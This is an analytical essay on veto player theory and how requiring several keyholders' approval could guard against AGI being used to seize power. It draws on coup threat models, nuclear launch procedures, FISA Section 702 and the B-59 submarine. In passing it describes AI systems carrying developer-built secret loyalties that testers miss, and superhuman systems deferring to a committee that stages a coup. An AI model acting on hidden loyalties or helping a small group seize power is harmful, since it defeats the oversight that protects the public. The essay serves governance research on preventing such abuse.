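# Veto player theory and the protection offered by multiple AGI keyholders

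## What veto players are, and who would hold the keys to AGI

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The United States Senate is one, because no federal bill becomes law without its consent. Political scientists developed veto player theory in the 1990s to explain why some governments change policy easily and others hardly at all. The theory is also relevant to the newer question of who should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. A leader who controlled such a system alone could use it to seize power. A commonly proposed safeguard is to require several people or governments to approve a dangerous use before it can go ahead. Each of them is a keyholder, meaning a person or body whose approval counts towards permitting a specified use of AGI.

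A keyholder is not necessarily a veto player. If a board of seven directors can act with four votes, each director holds a key, but none can block a decision alone.

### The case for more than one approval

Even dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state, argues that AI removes this dependence. AI systems that replace soldiers and civil servants could be loyal to one leader. Developers could also build in secret loyalties that testers fail to detect, and these systems could pass those loyalties on to successors they help build. Or a few executives and officials could keep the strongest capabilities to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons before anyone else can respond.

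One of the report's scenarios begins with very little malice. A military rushes to buy autonomous robots because tensions with a rival are rising. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. In some circumstances, the robots will then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused.

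The likelihood of a takeover is still guesswork. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. This figure deserves little weight because it combines gut estimates with a simple model that is itself based on gut estimates. The breakdown is more useful. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government first.

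Forethought wants rules that restore the ability to refuse orders, which people lose when AI replaces them. For military AI, orders could pass down through human officers who each command a small group of machines. Alternatively, an order could require approval from several high-ranking officials, with more approvers for larger changes of strategy, and a court could veto unlawful orders. Inside an AI company, access to a model that lacks safeguards would require permission from several people. Contracts between companies and governments could give each side a veto over particularly dangerous projects or deployments. For countries, the precedent is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against third parties without each other's consent.

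Forethought thinks the contracts are particularly promising because they are relatively easy to put in place and address a significant part of the risk. However, one of the two largest routes in the breakdown by nonplus is a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. A contract that gives vetoes only to those two parties stops either from acting alone but doesn't stop them from acting together.

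### Veto player theory

The theory of when vetoes hold comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) compares governments by asking whose agreement each one needs to change policy. Scholars had been comparing them by whether they were presidential or parliamentary, had one chamber or two, and had two parties or many. Those categories are little help when systems differ in several ways at once. The United States has a president, two chambers and two weak parties, while Denmark has a parliamentary government, one chamber and many strong parties, and it is hard to tell from those labels which can change its laws more easily.

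A veto player can be a single person or a group that votes. Tsebelis's book *Veto Players* (2002) distinguishes two sources of the power to refuse. Institutional veto players get it from the constitution, as the president, the House and the Senate do in the United States. Partisan veto players get it from the political system, as the parties in a Western European governing coalition do. No constitution names those parties, but the coalition cannot legislate without them. An AGI project could contain both kinds. Its charter might list a president, a board and a company as keyholders, while one faction controls two of the three.

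Tsebelis derives three predictions about how hard the status quo is to change:

- Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows.
- Change becomes harder as the distance between their preferences grows.
- Change becomes harder as each group among them becomes more cohesive, cohesion being how similar the preferences are inside the group.

All three rest on the same reasoning. A veto player accepts only what it prefers to the status quo, so a proposal can succeed only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo. The set of such outcomes is called the winset. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset but never enlarge it, and leaves it unchanged if the new player's preferences lie among those of the others. Veto players who want very different things agree on few improvements. Cohesion makes change harder because a united committee lacks the many possible majorities of a divided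 one, where a proposal that fails with one majority may succeed with another.

A later textbook chapter, also called *Veto Players* (2013), derives the result about number and distance without assuming an order in which the players act. Predicting which change will win also requires knowing who makes the proposal and who can only respond.

The European Union illustrates how the number of veto players affects lawmaking. Its Council of Ministers used to decide by unanimity, which made every government a veto player. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting. According to *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000), hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years. Tsebelis also found that parliamentary democracies with one or few veto players passed significant laws on working time and conditions more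 often than those with many, particularly when the many veto players' policy positions were far apart. This is decent evidence about ordinary legislation, but AGI is a very different case. Parliaments pass hundreds of laws in public, whereas a group of keyholders might face one decisive request in secret.

Veto player theory also predicts when policy will stay the same, but not when it will change. Many veto players with distant preferences will keep policy where it is, while having a single veto player makes change possible but does not guarantee it. A lone commander of AGI may never abuse it, but everyone else depends on that person's restraint. Abuse here means using AGI to take power or rights from people outside the keyholder group without lawful authority.

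Veto player theory was designed to explain policy stability, meaning the impossibility of large departures from the status quo, and its effects on how long governments last and how independent judges and officials become. Tsebelis describes himself as "agnostic" about whether stability is good. He argues that commitment to the status quo may be preferable once civil rights are in place, while decisive change is good when a small minority controls the government, as in France before the Revolution or in apartheid South Africa. Whether people like stability depends on whether they like the status quo. Tsebelis calls this a tautology and says he is surprised by how often people ignore it.

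Vetoes over an AGI system protect the people outside the keyholder group as long as nobody has seized power, but if an abuse succeeds and becomes the new status quo, the same vetoes make it harder to reverse.

Tsebelis traces part of veto player theory to James Madison, whose older argument for vetoes is closer to the AGI problem than anything about labour law. Madison was worried about abuse, and he defended the United States Senate by arguing that the "improbability of sinister combinations" would grow with the dissimilarity of the two chambers. A rule that requires only a certain number of signatures can easily fail to ensure that the signatories differ.

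### Four kinds of key

Proposals for AI attach keys to different acts, and a person with a say over one act may have none over another.

The training run is the earliest point at which anyone can refuse. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a United States government project in which staff would need a board's approval before training a large model at a new scale of computing power. The board would judge technical safety. The design does not address the concentration of power, so the board's veto is meant to prevent accidents and may or may not also prevent abuse.

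A key over deployment covers whether anyone may use the model, for which purposes, and with access to which systems and data. It has to cover use inside the project as well as release to the public, because a leader could use AGI for a coup without releasing it. Keyholders can approve a whole class of uses, as when a board permits a model to do research, or approve each order separately, as in the military rule that Forethought suggests. Approving each order gives keyholders far more to decide and far more chances to refuse.

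The model specification is the document that sets out how an AI system should behave and whose orders it should follow. A key over changes to the specification may matter more than the key over deployment, because the specification can determine whether the system waits for the other keyholders' approval. A leader who could rewrite it alone, and have the system retrained to match, could delete that requirement.

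The last kind is access to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever holds them can run it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on protected models, and for at least one designated custodian to take part when the operation involves weights. The technical lock can split a cryptographic secret between the approvers so that neither can act alone. The standard is mainly meant to guard against a single compromised insider. It also repeats official guidance that organisations consider rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and that they weigh the risk of delay in an emergency.

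These keys protect only as well as the weakest one. Someone who copies the weights to outside computers can run the model without going through the board that approves deployment, however carefully its members vote.

The right to sign does not by itself give a keyholder control. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argues that control exists only where someone can notice that something is badly wrong, contest the decision, halt the system and undo the result, and stands to lose something by doing nothing. On this account, organisations give up control one delegation at a time until nobody is in a position to refuse, and a keyholder who approves every request has already given it up.

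### Earlier proposals for shared control

The idea of a shared lock is older than the current worry about coups. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, called it "shareable execution control". In the simplest version, a computer system runs only after several users have entered their passwords. In the agenda's example, two institutes each fear that the other will take risks with a new AI technology. Each grants the other some control over its own use of the technology, which gives both a reason not to race.

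The same agenda leaves open whether shutdown should need the consent of all overseers or the command of any one. Requiring everyone's consent gives each overseer a veto over stopping the system, so it keeps running when they disagree, whereas letting any one of them stop it gives each a veto over running it. Under the second rule, a malicious actor could threaten to switch off a system that society depends on. The agenda therefore recommends that only highly secure and trustworthy institutions have this access, and that others be able to revoke it.

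In 2024, researchers on the governance of computing power proposed modifying AI chips so that a large training run could begin only after several parties had all signed it cryptographically. Any one of them could therefore veto the run. The signatories could be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The researchers called the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. They compared it with permissive action links, the security systems that require several authorised people to unlock a nuclear weapon.

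They also warned that their proposed shared switch would make it harder for a lone actor to impose huge risks on everyone else, but could give enormous power to every party with a veto. Well-meant vetoes have blocked desirable progress in other fields. A party that must judge a training run also needs to know what the run is for, which its developers may have good reasons to keep secret.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns chips that enforce agreed rules, presents the same power more favourably. If any approver can halt the whole industry, AI development goes ahead only with the consent of all major stakeholders, which could be a justified demand for a technology with global and possibly existential consequences. This seems right for the stakeholders who hold a veto, but everyone else must hope that one of them will refuse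 on their behalf.

Forethought describes the danger of appointing a committee to settle the ambiguous passages that any model specification will contain, and training AI systems to follow its judgments. If widely deployed superhuman systems deferred to the committee completely, it could stage a coup. Courts interpret the law today without posing this danger because the military would be unlikely to support a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of parliament and government, whereas AI systems trained to defer to the committee would support it. The committee could follow its voting rule to the letter throughout, and most committees have fewer than 25 members, the number nonplus uses to mark extreme concentration. So we need to find out whether any given set of keys to AGI blocks abuse or merely records an agreement that the holders already share.

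## Specifying which acts need approval and what happens without it

A veto protects the default, which is whatever happens when the keyholders fail to agree. The founders of an AGI project choose this default when they write the rules, whether or not they notice. Suppose the system sits idle until every keyholder approves a use. If a leader wants it to help rig an election, one refusal keeps it idle. Now suppose the system is already running under an instruction to spy on the leader's opponents, and the same keyholders must all approve any change to its instructions. One refusal then keeps the spying going.

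### Vetoes lock in good and bad alike

In a footnote to his book, Tsebelis concedes that "winset of the default outcome" would be more exact than "winset of the status quo". He keeps the shorter phrase because the two coincide in most parliaments. They can differ, and in budgeting, the way the default is drafted affects who gains from deadlock. Some countries repeat last year's amounts if parliament passes no new budget. In the United States, agencies without new funding have to stop much of their work, so deadlock favours whoever minds a shutdown least.

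Research on public finances suggests that vetoes preserve bad policy about as well as good. Tsebelis cites work by Robert Franzese, who found that rich countries with many veto players kept their existing deficit patterns, whether that meant heavy borrowing, as in Italy, or light borrowing, as in Switzerland. Daniel Treisman studied inflation in 87 countries during the 1970s and 1980s. In federal countries, which tend to have many veto players, inflation stayed low if the country was rich and high if it was developing.

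Conrad and Moore's *What Stops the Torture?* (2010) offers the closest evidence on abuse, as opposed to deficits. It statistically compares states whose agents were already torturing prisoners to find which political institutions made a state more likely to stop. A state that tortured in one year had a 93% chance of torturing in the next. At that rate, about half would still be torturing nine or ten years later.

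They focus on the relationship between a country's leaders and its jailers and interrogators. Torture ends when leaders back institutions that discourage jailers and interrogators from using it, and some political systems make leaders more likely to do so. States facing violent dissent rarely stopped torturing. Once the violence was over, states with popular suffrage and a free press were considerably more likely to stop, while states with more veto points were less likely to. Veto player theory predicts the effect of veto points, because ending an established practice requires a new policy.

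The direction of this result probably carries over to an AGI system already running under a bad instruction, but the size of the effect does not. A government that wants to end torture has to change the behaviour of thousands of people across many prisons, whereas a project might halt an AGI system by cancelling one set of credentials. The sample also leaves out states that were not torturing to begin with, so the result is compatible with vetoes making torture less likely to start. And countries with many veto points differ from other countries in ways that a statistical model may not capture.

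The finding about suffrage and the press is more worrying for AGI than the one about vetoes. Outside pressure on governments seems to have helped end abuses that vetoes helped preserve, and a small group of keyholders who decide in secret would face very little of that pressure.

### Start keys and stop keys

Turning a start key counts towards the approval an act needs. If all keyholders must turn theirs, any one of them can prevent the act by refusing. A stop key lets its holder halt an act already under way without anyone else's agreement. A plan for an AGI consortium modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat includes kill switches, which are stop keys if one member can use them alone.

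Many designs require approval only to start a use of AGI, perhaps because people picture a single dramatic request, such as permission to launch a weapon. But most uses will continue for months after the keyholders approve them, and will change along the way. A charter that requires approval for "deployment" leaves open whether staff need permission to give a deployed system new instructions, connect it to a new database, or run ten thousand copies instead of ten. Each of these changes can turn a harmless use into an abuse. The list of acts that need approval therefore has to include continuing a use and changing it, and each approval should state the purpose, the data, the scale and the end date.

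Tsebelis gives a reason not to apply one rule to every act. A country may need quick decisions in one area and stability in another, and the same set of veto players cannot supply both. Countries deal with this by assigning different decisions to different groups. The United States leaves monetary policy to an independent agency instead of requiring the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, while Scandinavian countries settle wages through bargaining among employers, unions and the government. For AGI, the natural division is between starting and stopping. It makes sense to require many approvals to start a dangerous use, because starting one should be hard. Requiring the same approvals to stop it would make stopping hard too, when it should usually be easy.

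### One objection among five

Suppose five keyholders unanimously approve an AGI system that watches government networks for intruders. Thirty days later, someone changes its instructions so it also reads the private messages of opposition politicians. Four of the keyholders are content with this, but the fifth finds out at once and objects.

Under a standing authorisation, the surveillance continues until all five keyholders agree to end it. She can propose ending it, but the other four will refuse. Even if four keyholders objected, a single one who benefited from the surveillance could keep it going.

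If the authorisation instead expires every 90 days unless all five keyholders renew it, the objector refuses and the system stops on day 90, after 60 days of surveillance. An abuse that begins just after a renewal can run for almost the full 90 days, and one that begins at a random moment will run for 45 on average. This is much better than letting the abuse continue indefinitely, but it can't be relied on to stop an abuse that takes less than three months, such as a coup, which could be over in a weekend.

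If each keyholder has a stop key, the surveillance ends on the day the objector learns of it. An authorisation that expires has almost the same effect when the interval is short, because a keyholder who must renew it every morning can halt the system every morning. But to use a stop key, a keyholder has to notice the abuse and openly defy four powerful colleagues, while expiry stops the system even if she is absent, confused or too frightened to sign.

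All three rules have drawbacks. A standing authorisation lets legitimate work continue without interruption, but keyholders who know they cannot withdraw an approval may refuse good uses at the outset.

Expiry creates regular opportunities for hold-ups, in which a keyholder withholds approval of something useful to extract a concession on something else. With five keyholders and four renewals a year, there are 20 such opportunities annually. If each keyholder independently has a 2% chance of refusing a legitimate renewal, each renewal has about a 10% chance of failing, and the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 33%. Frequent renewals also encourage keyholders to sign without reading.

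Stop keys allow a hold-up at any time. They are particularly dangerous once hospitals or power grids depend on the system, a threat the ARCHES research agenda raised. The rule for restarting also matters. If a restart needs all five keyholders, one person can permanently shut down a legitimate use. If it needs only the other four, they can resume the surveillance as soon as they have voted.

For most dangerous uses, the best combination is probably to require unanimous approval to start, let each keyholder stop that use without halting the whole system, and have approval expire as a backstop. Where a sudden halt could kill people, the default should be a narrower mode of operation that the keyholders approved in advance.

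### An expiring power under pressure

Expiry has recently been less tidy in practice than on paper for Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The 2008 law let intelligence agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. Congress gave the law an expiry date. The programme also needed approval from a secret court, and each approval lasted at most a year.

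The law was due to expire on 20 April 2026. The Trump administration wanted to renew it for 18 months without reforms but met opposition in both parties, according to CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*, so Congress extended the law by ten days. Congress then extended it again, by 45 days, as Del Valle (2026) reported in *Congress keeps kicking surveillance reform down the road*. On 11 June the House voted down a further extension, and the law lapsed the next day for the first time since its passage.

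The surveillance continued because a transition clause keeps existing orders in force until they expire. The court had approved the programme on 17 March, about a month before the original deadline, so the agencies can go on collecting until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law that authorised the collection ended. The Brennan Center points out that companies have tested this kind of clause before. When the predecessor of Section 702 lapsed in 2008, Yahoo refused to comply with a directive, and the court ordered it to obey.

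The same gap would defeat a 90-day limit on AGI. If staff could issue a one-year task on day 89, the task would outlast the authorisation by almost a year. Every permission derived from an authorisation has to end when the authorisation does. The system should also stop without an operator having to switch it off, for instance because its credentials have expired.

The deadline also gave several people something to bargain with. Three days after the lapse, Viviani (2026) reported in *Trump won't back FISA renewal unless Save America Act passed too* that the president had tied the law to an unrelated bill on voting. Privacy advocates held out for a rule requiring agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. One of them, Senator Ron Wyden, said in Sledge's (2026) *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*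 that he had never felt so close to real reform. An expiry rule cannot allow principled refusals and forbid hold-ups, because the two look the same from the outside.

Supporters of the law meanwhile looked for ways around the deadlock. Some wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass, before a less supportive Congress took over. Six days before the lapse, two senior senators urged the administration to find other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The government had said that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relied on the programme. People who depend this heavily on a power will look for another legal basis when it expires, and an AGI project would have to rule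 out such a basis in advance. Congress had still not restored the law by 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

The arrangement has a default worth copying. When the court's approval runs out, the agencies will still be able to conduct surveillance, but they will generally have to apply for an individual order for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This slower, more closely supervised process makes a lapse easier to tolerate, and so makes the threat of one more believable.

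### What deadlock leaves to the staff

Keyholders do not operate an AGI system themselves. Staff turn their decisions into instructions, and the staff gain freedom when the keyholders disagree.

Tsebelis makes this argument about courts and officials. Politicians who dislike a court's interpretation of a law can pass a new law to overrule it, but only if all the veto players agree. A court that stays within the range of their disagreements is safe from being overruled, because at least one of them will prefer its interpretation to any proposed correction. Tsebelis explains the US Supreme Court's decisions on school desegregation and abortion this way, and those decisions changed the country more than most laws have. The European Court of Justice pushed European integration forward while governments needed unanimity to legislate, and its role declined after they adopted qualified majority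 voting. Officials also benefit from disagreement among veto players. Susanne Lohmann found that the German central bank was more independent when opposing majorities controlled the two houses of parliament.

An example shows how much discretion the staff of an AGI project could gain. The staff choose, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much of the public's private data the system may use. Each of five keyholders has an ideal point, the outcome he or she likes best, and prefers outcomes closer to it. The ideal points are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, and all five keyholders must agree to any correction of the staff's choice.

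If the staff settle on 7, the keyholder at 8 will block any reduction and the others will block any increase. At every point from 2 to 8, some keyholder will block any given change, so the staff can choose freely within that range. If they go to 10, all five will accept some reduction. The keyholder at 8 will accept any level between 6 and 10, and where in that range the correction lands depends on who proposes it. A single leader with an ideal point of 5 could have corrected any departure from 5, so adding keyholders has weakened the leader and strengthened the staff.

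This freedom can be useful, because staff whom no single keyholder can discipline can more easily refuse a keyholder's illegal order. But the theory gives no reason to expect that they will use it well. They could also secretly serve one keyholder, knowing that he will block any correction. Tsebelis observes that officials with several masters can play them off against each other. If AI systems replace the staff, whatever interprets the instructions will have the same freedom.

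Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell argue that presidential systems, which have more veto players, write very detailed laws and leave officials less discretion than parliamentary systems do. Tsebelis replies that having several veto players can either reduce discretion or increase it. While the veto players agree, they will try to restrict officials, since they may not be able to correct them later, but where they disagree from the start, they can only pass vague laws. For an AGI project, this means writing detailed instructions for staff before the first deployment, when the keyholders still have a reason to compromise. Staff will probably settle any question the keyholders leave open at that stage.

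Stop keys also reduce the staff's freedom. If a halt counts as 0 on the scale in the example, the keyholder at 2 prefers a halt to any level above 4, so the staff can choose only levels from 2 to 4 instead of from 2 to 8. This assumes she knows which level the staff have chosen. If she learns about the system only from reports the staff write, they can run it at 8 and report that it is at 4.

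## Counting the keyholders who can refuse on their own judgement

A keyholder who learns about an AGI system only from its staff's reports may approve a use she would have refused had she seen it herself. A count of the names on the charter would still include her. Under veto player theory, the count should include only the people and bodies who could look at a proposed act, dislike it and stop it.

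Three questions decide whether a name belongs in that number:

- May the keyholder refuse because the act is wrong or unwise, or only because something is out of order in the request?
- Does the keyholder know what the act is and why someone wants it?
- Can the act go ahead without the keyholder's approval?

A keyholder has a real key if it may refuse on the merits, knows what it is approving and cannot be bypassed. Any other key is nominal. Nominal keys can still be useful. For example, a notary can't refuse to certify a document because it records a bad bargain, but can refuse if a signature is forged. A board that decides by majority counts as one keyholder because it can act without the consent of any particular director.

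### Who can refuse a nuclear launch

Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for shared control of AI, and the United States has published more about its launch procedures than any other nuclear power. A launch takes many people, but the president alone decides whether to launch. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president does not need the agreement of the military or Congress, and neither can overrule a launch order.

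*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of launch authority, describes the steps in a missile launch. The president proves his identity to a command centre with a code from a card. The command centre turns his order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which reaches the launch crews within seconds. The crews compare the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe. If the codes match, the two officers in each missile crew turn their keys at the same moment.

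Matching codes prove that the order is genuine, but not that it is wise or lawful. Officers in an underground bunker have almost no way to find out, because the message doesn't include the president's reasons or any information about whether the country has been attacked. The US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) states that the purpose of the two-person rule is to make sure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized ...". The rule guards against a rogue officer but doesn't cover a rogue president.

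The launch can also go ahead without most of these officers. A squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two, and the votes of two crews are enough to fire, so all six officers in the other three crews can refuse and the missiles will still fly. To stop them, at least one officer in each of four crews would have to refuse, and that would stop only one squadron. In the 1970s Harold Hering, an air force major training for this job, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the air force discharged him.

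The senior officers who take the order from the president are better placed because they see the warning data, can ask him questions, and must by law refuse an illegal order. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that he could not imagine them simply carrying out an illegal order. But he described their duty as asking for more information rather than saying no. The Congressional Research Service likewise expects doubts about legality to lead to consultations and a changed order more often than a refusal.

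Greg Weaver, another of Knight-Boyle's interviewees with experience of nuclear planning, argued that a strike killing 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if it would demonstrably save 170 million Americans. An officer who thought such a strike lawful but reckless would have no right to refuse it. Weaver is not very worried about a president who goes mad on an ordinary day, but he sees much less protection against one who behaves erratically during a war, when far more orders are lawful.

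| Role in a US launch | May refuse on the merits? | Knows what the order is for? | Can the launch go ahead without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launch officer | No | No | Yes |
| Head of Strategic Command | Only if the order is illegal | Usually | Possibly, by another route |
| Secretary of Defense | May advise against it | Usually | Yes |
| Congress | Has no part in the decision | No | Yes |
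| President | Yes | Yes, but may have under ten minutes | No, unless he has delegated the power |

By this count there is one real keyholder, and in August 1945 there may have been none. Knight-Boyle points out that the Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff approved the directive to bomb Hiroshima, and that President Truman had not initiated it. Truman could have prevented the bombing, so he held a stop key. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he forbade dropping another atomic bomb without his express authority, which gave him a start key as well.

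### Informal keys and second keyholders

Officials have twice tried to add a key without changing the rules. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check any launch order with him or the Secretary of State. General Mark Milley, then the country's top military officer, asked officers to call him if President Trump gave such an order in the last days of his first term. Knight-Boyle notes that the officers did not have to comply in either case, and that Schlesinger and Milley might have been unable to stop an order once they heard of it.

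In *NC3 Decision Making*, the historian Wellerstein (2019) asks people who think the military would block a mad order, "why not formalize it?" If someone ought to have a veto, the rules should name that person, and if nobody should, the rules should make that clear. He thinks an improvised veto may be the worst arrangement, because nobody knows in advance whether it will hold unless the order is obviously mad.

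Knight-Boyle has three objections to naming a second keyholder. Giving an unelected official a veto over the commander-in-chief is constitutionally doubtful. The usual candidate, the Secretary of Defense, is a weak check because the president appoints them. And if the second keyholder were dead, out of reach or opposed, the country might be unable to respond to an attack. One proposal that Wellerstein discusses would meet the last objection by requiring the consent of the next two people in the line of succession, but letting the president decide alone if they can't be reached in time. For AGI this exception would be dangerous, since a leader who wanted to act alone would only have to make the others hard to reach. It is also less necessary, because few uses of AGI will be as urgent as responding to incoming missiles, and those that are could be narrowly approved in advance.

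Other countries appear to have more keyholders, though secrecy makes all of this uncertain. According to Wellerstein's survey, Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the general staff each carry a case that can authorise a strike, and at least two of them must do so. It is unclear whether one of the two must be the president. In France, the president holds half of the codes and a senior officer on his staff the other half.

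China and Israel show why we have to count people rather than posts. China's system reportedly needs the heads of two committees, but one man heads both, so it in effect has one keyholder. Israel's reportedly needs the prime minister and the defence minister. When one person holds both offices, as prime ministers often have, another minister receives the second key. An AGI charter should likewise give the second key to someone else when one person holds both posts.

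### What happened on submarine B-59

The example people cite most often in favour of an extra key comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, American forces were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, came close to using it. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, was on board and helped dissuade him.

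In the popular version, Arkhipov cast a veto. The captain, Savitsky, ordered the torpedo readied while the submarine was under water and practice depth charges were exploding around it. Peace News reports that he needed the consent of Arkhipov and of the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and that Arkhipov refused. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) reports that Maslennikov had already agreed, and that his and the captain's consent would normally have been enough. Arkhipov's consent was needed only because he happened to be aboard.

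The account of what happened under water comes from Vadim Orlov, the submarine's radio intelligence officer, whose recollections appear in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). Orlov says the captain mastered his anger and decided to surface after consulting the other two men, but that consultation could have been a veto or just a conversation.

Other submariners describe a crisis on the surface. The National Security Archive (2022), which collects declassified documents, interviewed Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group. In his account, B-59 had come up to charge its batteries when American aircraft and ships dazzled and frightened Savitsky with searchlights and gunfire. Savitsky thought war had begun, called for an urgent dive and ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway.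 Arkhipov, still up on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, so he called Savitsky back and calmed him down.

These accounts conflict in places. Ketov said that the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Peace News, drawing on the historian Serhii Plokhy, reports that Savitsky reached the control room and gave the order there before Arkhipov shouted down to stop. Neither Ketov nor Orlov witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public statement, in 1997, he avoided the subject of nuclear weapons and did not mention his own role.

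The consent rule is uncertain too. The Maritime Executive quotes Ketov as remembering that an admiral told the captains to use the torpedo in three cases: a hole in the hull below the waterline, a hole above it from enemy fire, or an order from Moscow. That list does not mention the consent of other officers. A separate officer guarded the torpedo and carried the only keys for loading it, but he was junior to the captain and probably counts as a nominal keyholder.

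If the consent rule existed, B-59 had three keyholders and one of them, Arkhipov, refused. If it didn't, the submarine had a single keyholder, the captain, and a senior colleague who could see something he could not. Either way, the outcome depended heavily on Arkhipov's judgement and, in Ketov's version, on where he was standing. Arkhipov was not aboard any of the other three submarines in the group, each of which also carried a nuclear torpedo.

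### How much each extra key adds

Suppose every keyholder can refuse on their own judgement, and each would wrongly approve a given abuse with probability *p*. If they judge independently and all must agree, the chance that *n* of them approve is *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.2, a single keyholder would approve the abuse one time in five, and five keyholders would all approve it about one time in 3,000.

But keyholders often share a view. They may have read the same misleading briefing or belong to the same party, or they may all fear the same foreign enemy. Let *c* be the probability that they share one view and approve together, and suppose that otherwise they judge independently as before. The risk is then

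risk = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ

The table uses *p* = 0.2 and compares keyholders who never approve together in this way with keyholders who do so one time in ten.

| Number of keyholders | Risk if *c* = 0 | Risk if *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.1072 |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 0.1003 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.1000 |

In the right-hand column, the second key halves the risk and the third removes about a fifth of what remains. After that, more keys barely reduce the risk, because it cannot fall below *c*. The only way to get under 10% is to make the shared view less likely. Two keyholders with *c* = 0.02 have a risk of about 6%, which is lower than the risk for ten keyholders with *c* = 0.1.

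In the same formula, a nominal keyholder, who signs every request, approves with probability 1, and multiplying by 1 leaves the risk unchanged. If three of five keyholders sign without reading, the risk is the same as with only the other two, 13.6% instead of 10.03%. A keyholder whose preferences lie among those of the others may also add no protection, an effect Tsebelis describes as absorption.

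The numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has measured *p* or *c* for a group of AGI keyholders, and agreement in real life comes in degrees. The formula also treats the shared view as a matter of chance, which probably makes it understate the risk. A leader who plans an abuse can wait for a war scare, when colleagues are most likely to agree with him, or ask again after a refusal. If each request has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65%.

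Holding *p* fixed while *n* grows is also too simple. Wellerstein warns that small groups are prone to groupthink, while members of large groups may leave the responsibility to each other. If ten keyholders each approve with probability 0.9 because they assume somebody else has read the file, all ten will approve about 35% of the time even when they judge independently, which makes them less safe than one careful keyholder with *p* = 0.2.

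The American system for detecting missile attacks handles this problem better than the system for launching missiles. The warning teams compare data from infrared satellites and ground radars, which rely on different physics, so the same fault is unlikely to affect both. The launch crews all receive the same message and have nothing to compare it with. Some AGI keyholders should likewise have their own investigators and direct access to the system's logs, so that they don't depend on the briefing the others receive.

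### Veto players and the rule of law

The formula suggests that the number of keyholders matters up to a point. In *Veto Players and the Rule of Law in Emerging Democracies* (2004), Josephine Andrews and Gabriela Montinola compared countries that had become democracies in the late twentieth century and found that the rule of law was stronger in those with more veto players. They argue that politicians who share power find it harder to collude in taking bribes, and so have more to gain from laws that bind everyone.

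This is encouraging because collusion among a few powerful people is the danger with AGI. It is also compatible with Conrad and Moore's finding on torture, if veto players make abuses harder both to start and to end.

The number of veto players may be a proxy for party competition, though. Countries with several veto players tend to have competitive parties, and a party that expects to lose the next election has good reason to want independent courts. In that case the protection comes from rivalry, and a charter that names five friends of the same leader as keyholders will not reproduce it. Causation could also run the other way. A legislature can block a president only if he obeys the law when it votes against him, so a strong rule of law may make a nominal veto effective. Researchers also usually measure the rule of law with analysts' ratings, and analysts may rate a country higher because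 its institutions look balanced on paper.

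## Measuring how far apart the keyholders' preferences are

Five keyholders who are friends of the same leader may each have the right to refuse an abuse but no wish to do so. How much protection a keyholder adds therefore depends on both her own preferences and those of the other keyholders. Veto player theory treats preferences as positions on a line or a map, where distance represents disagreement. Anyone who knows the positions can work out which proposals a group would accept, but finding the positions of real people is much harder.

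### A single issue

Suppose the only question is how much of the public's private data an AGI system may use. The present level is 0, so positive numbers mean more data than today and negative numbers mean less. Each keyholder again prefers levels nearer to their ideal point.

A keyholder whose ideal point is 2 is two steps away from the status quo. She will accept any level less than two steps from her ideal point, which means anything between 0 and 4. The same reasoning works for other keyholders:

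| Ideal point | Levels the keyholder prefers to 0 |
|---|---|
| 2 | Between 0 and 4 |
| 3 | Between 0 and 6 |
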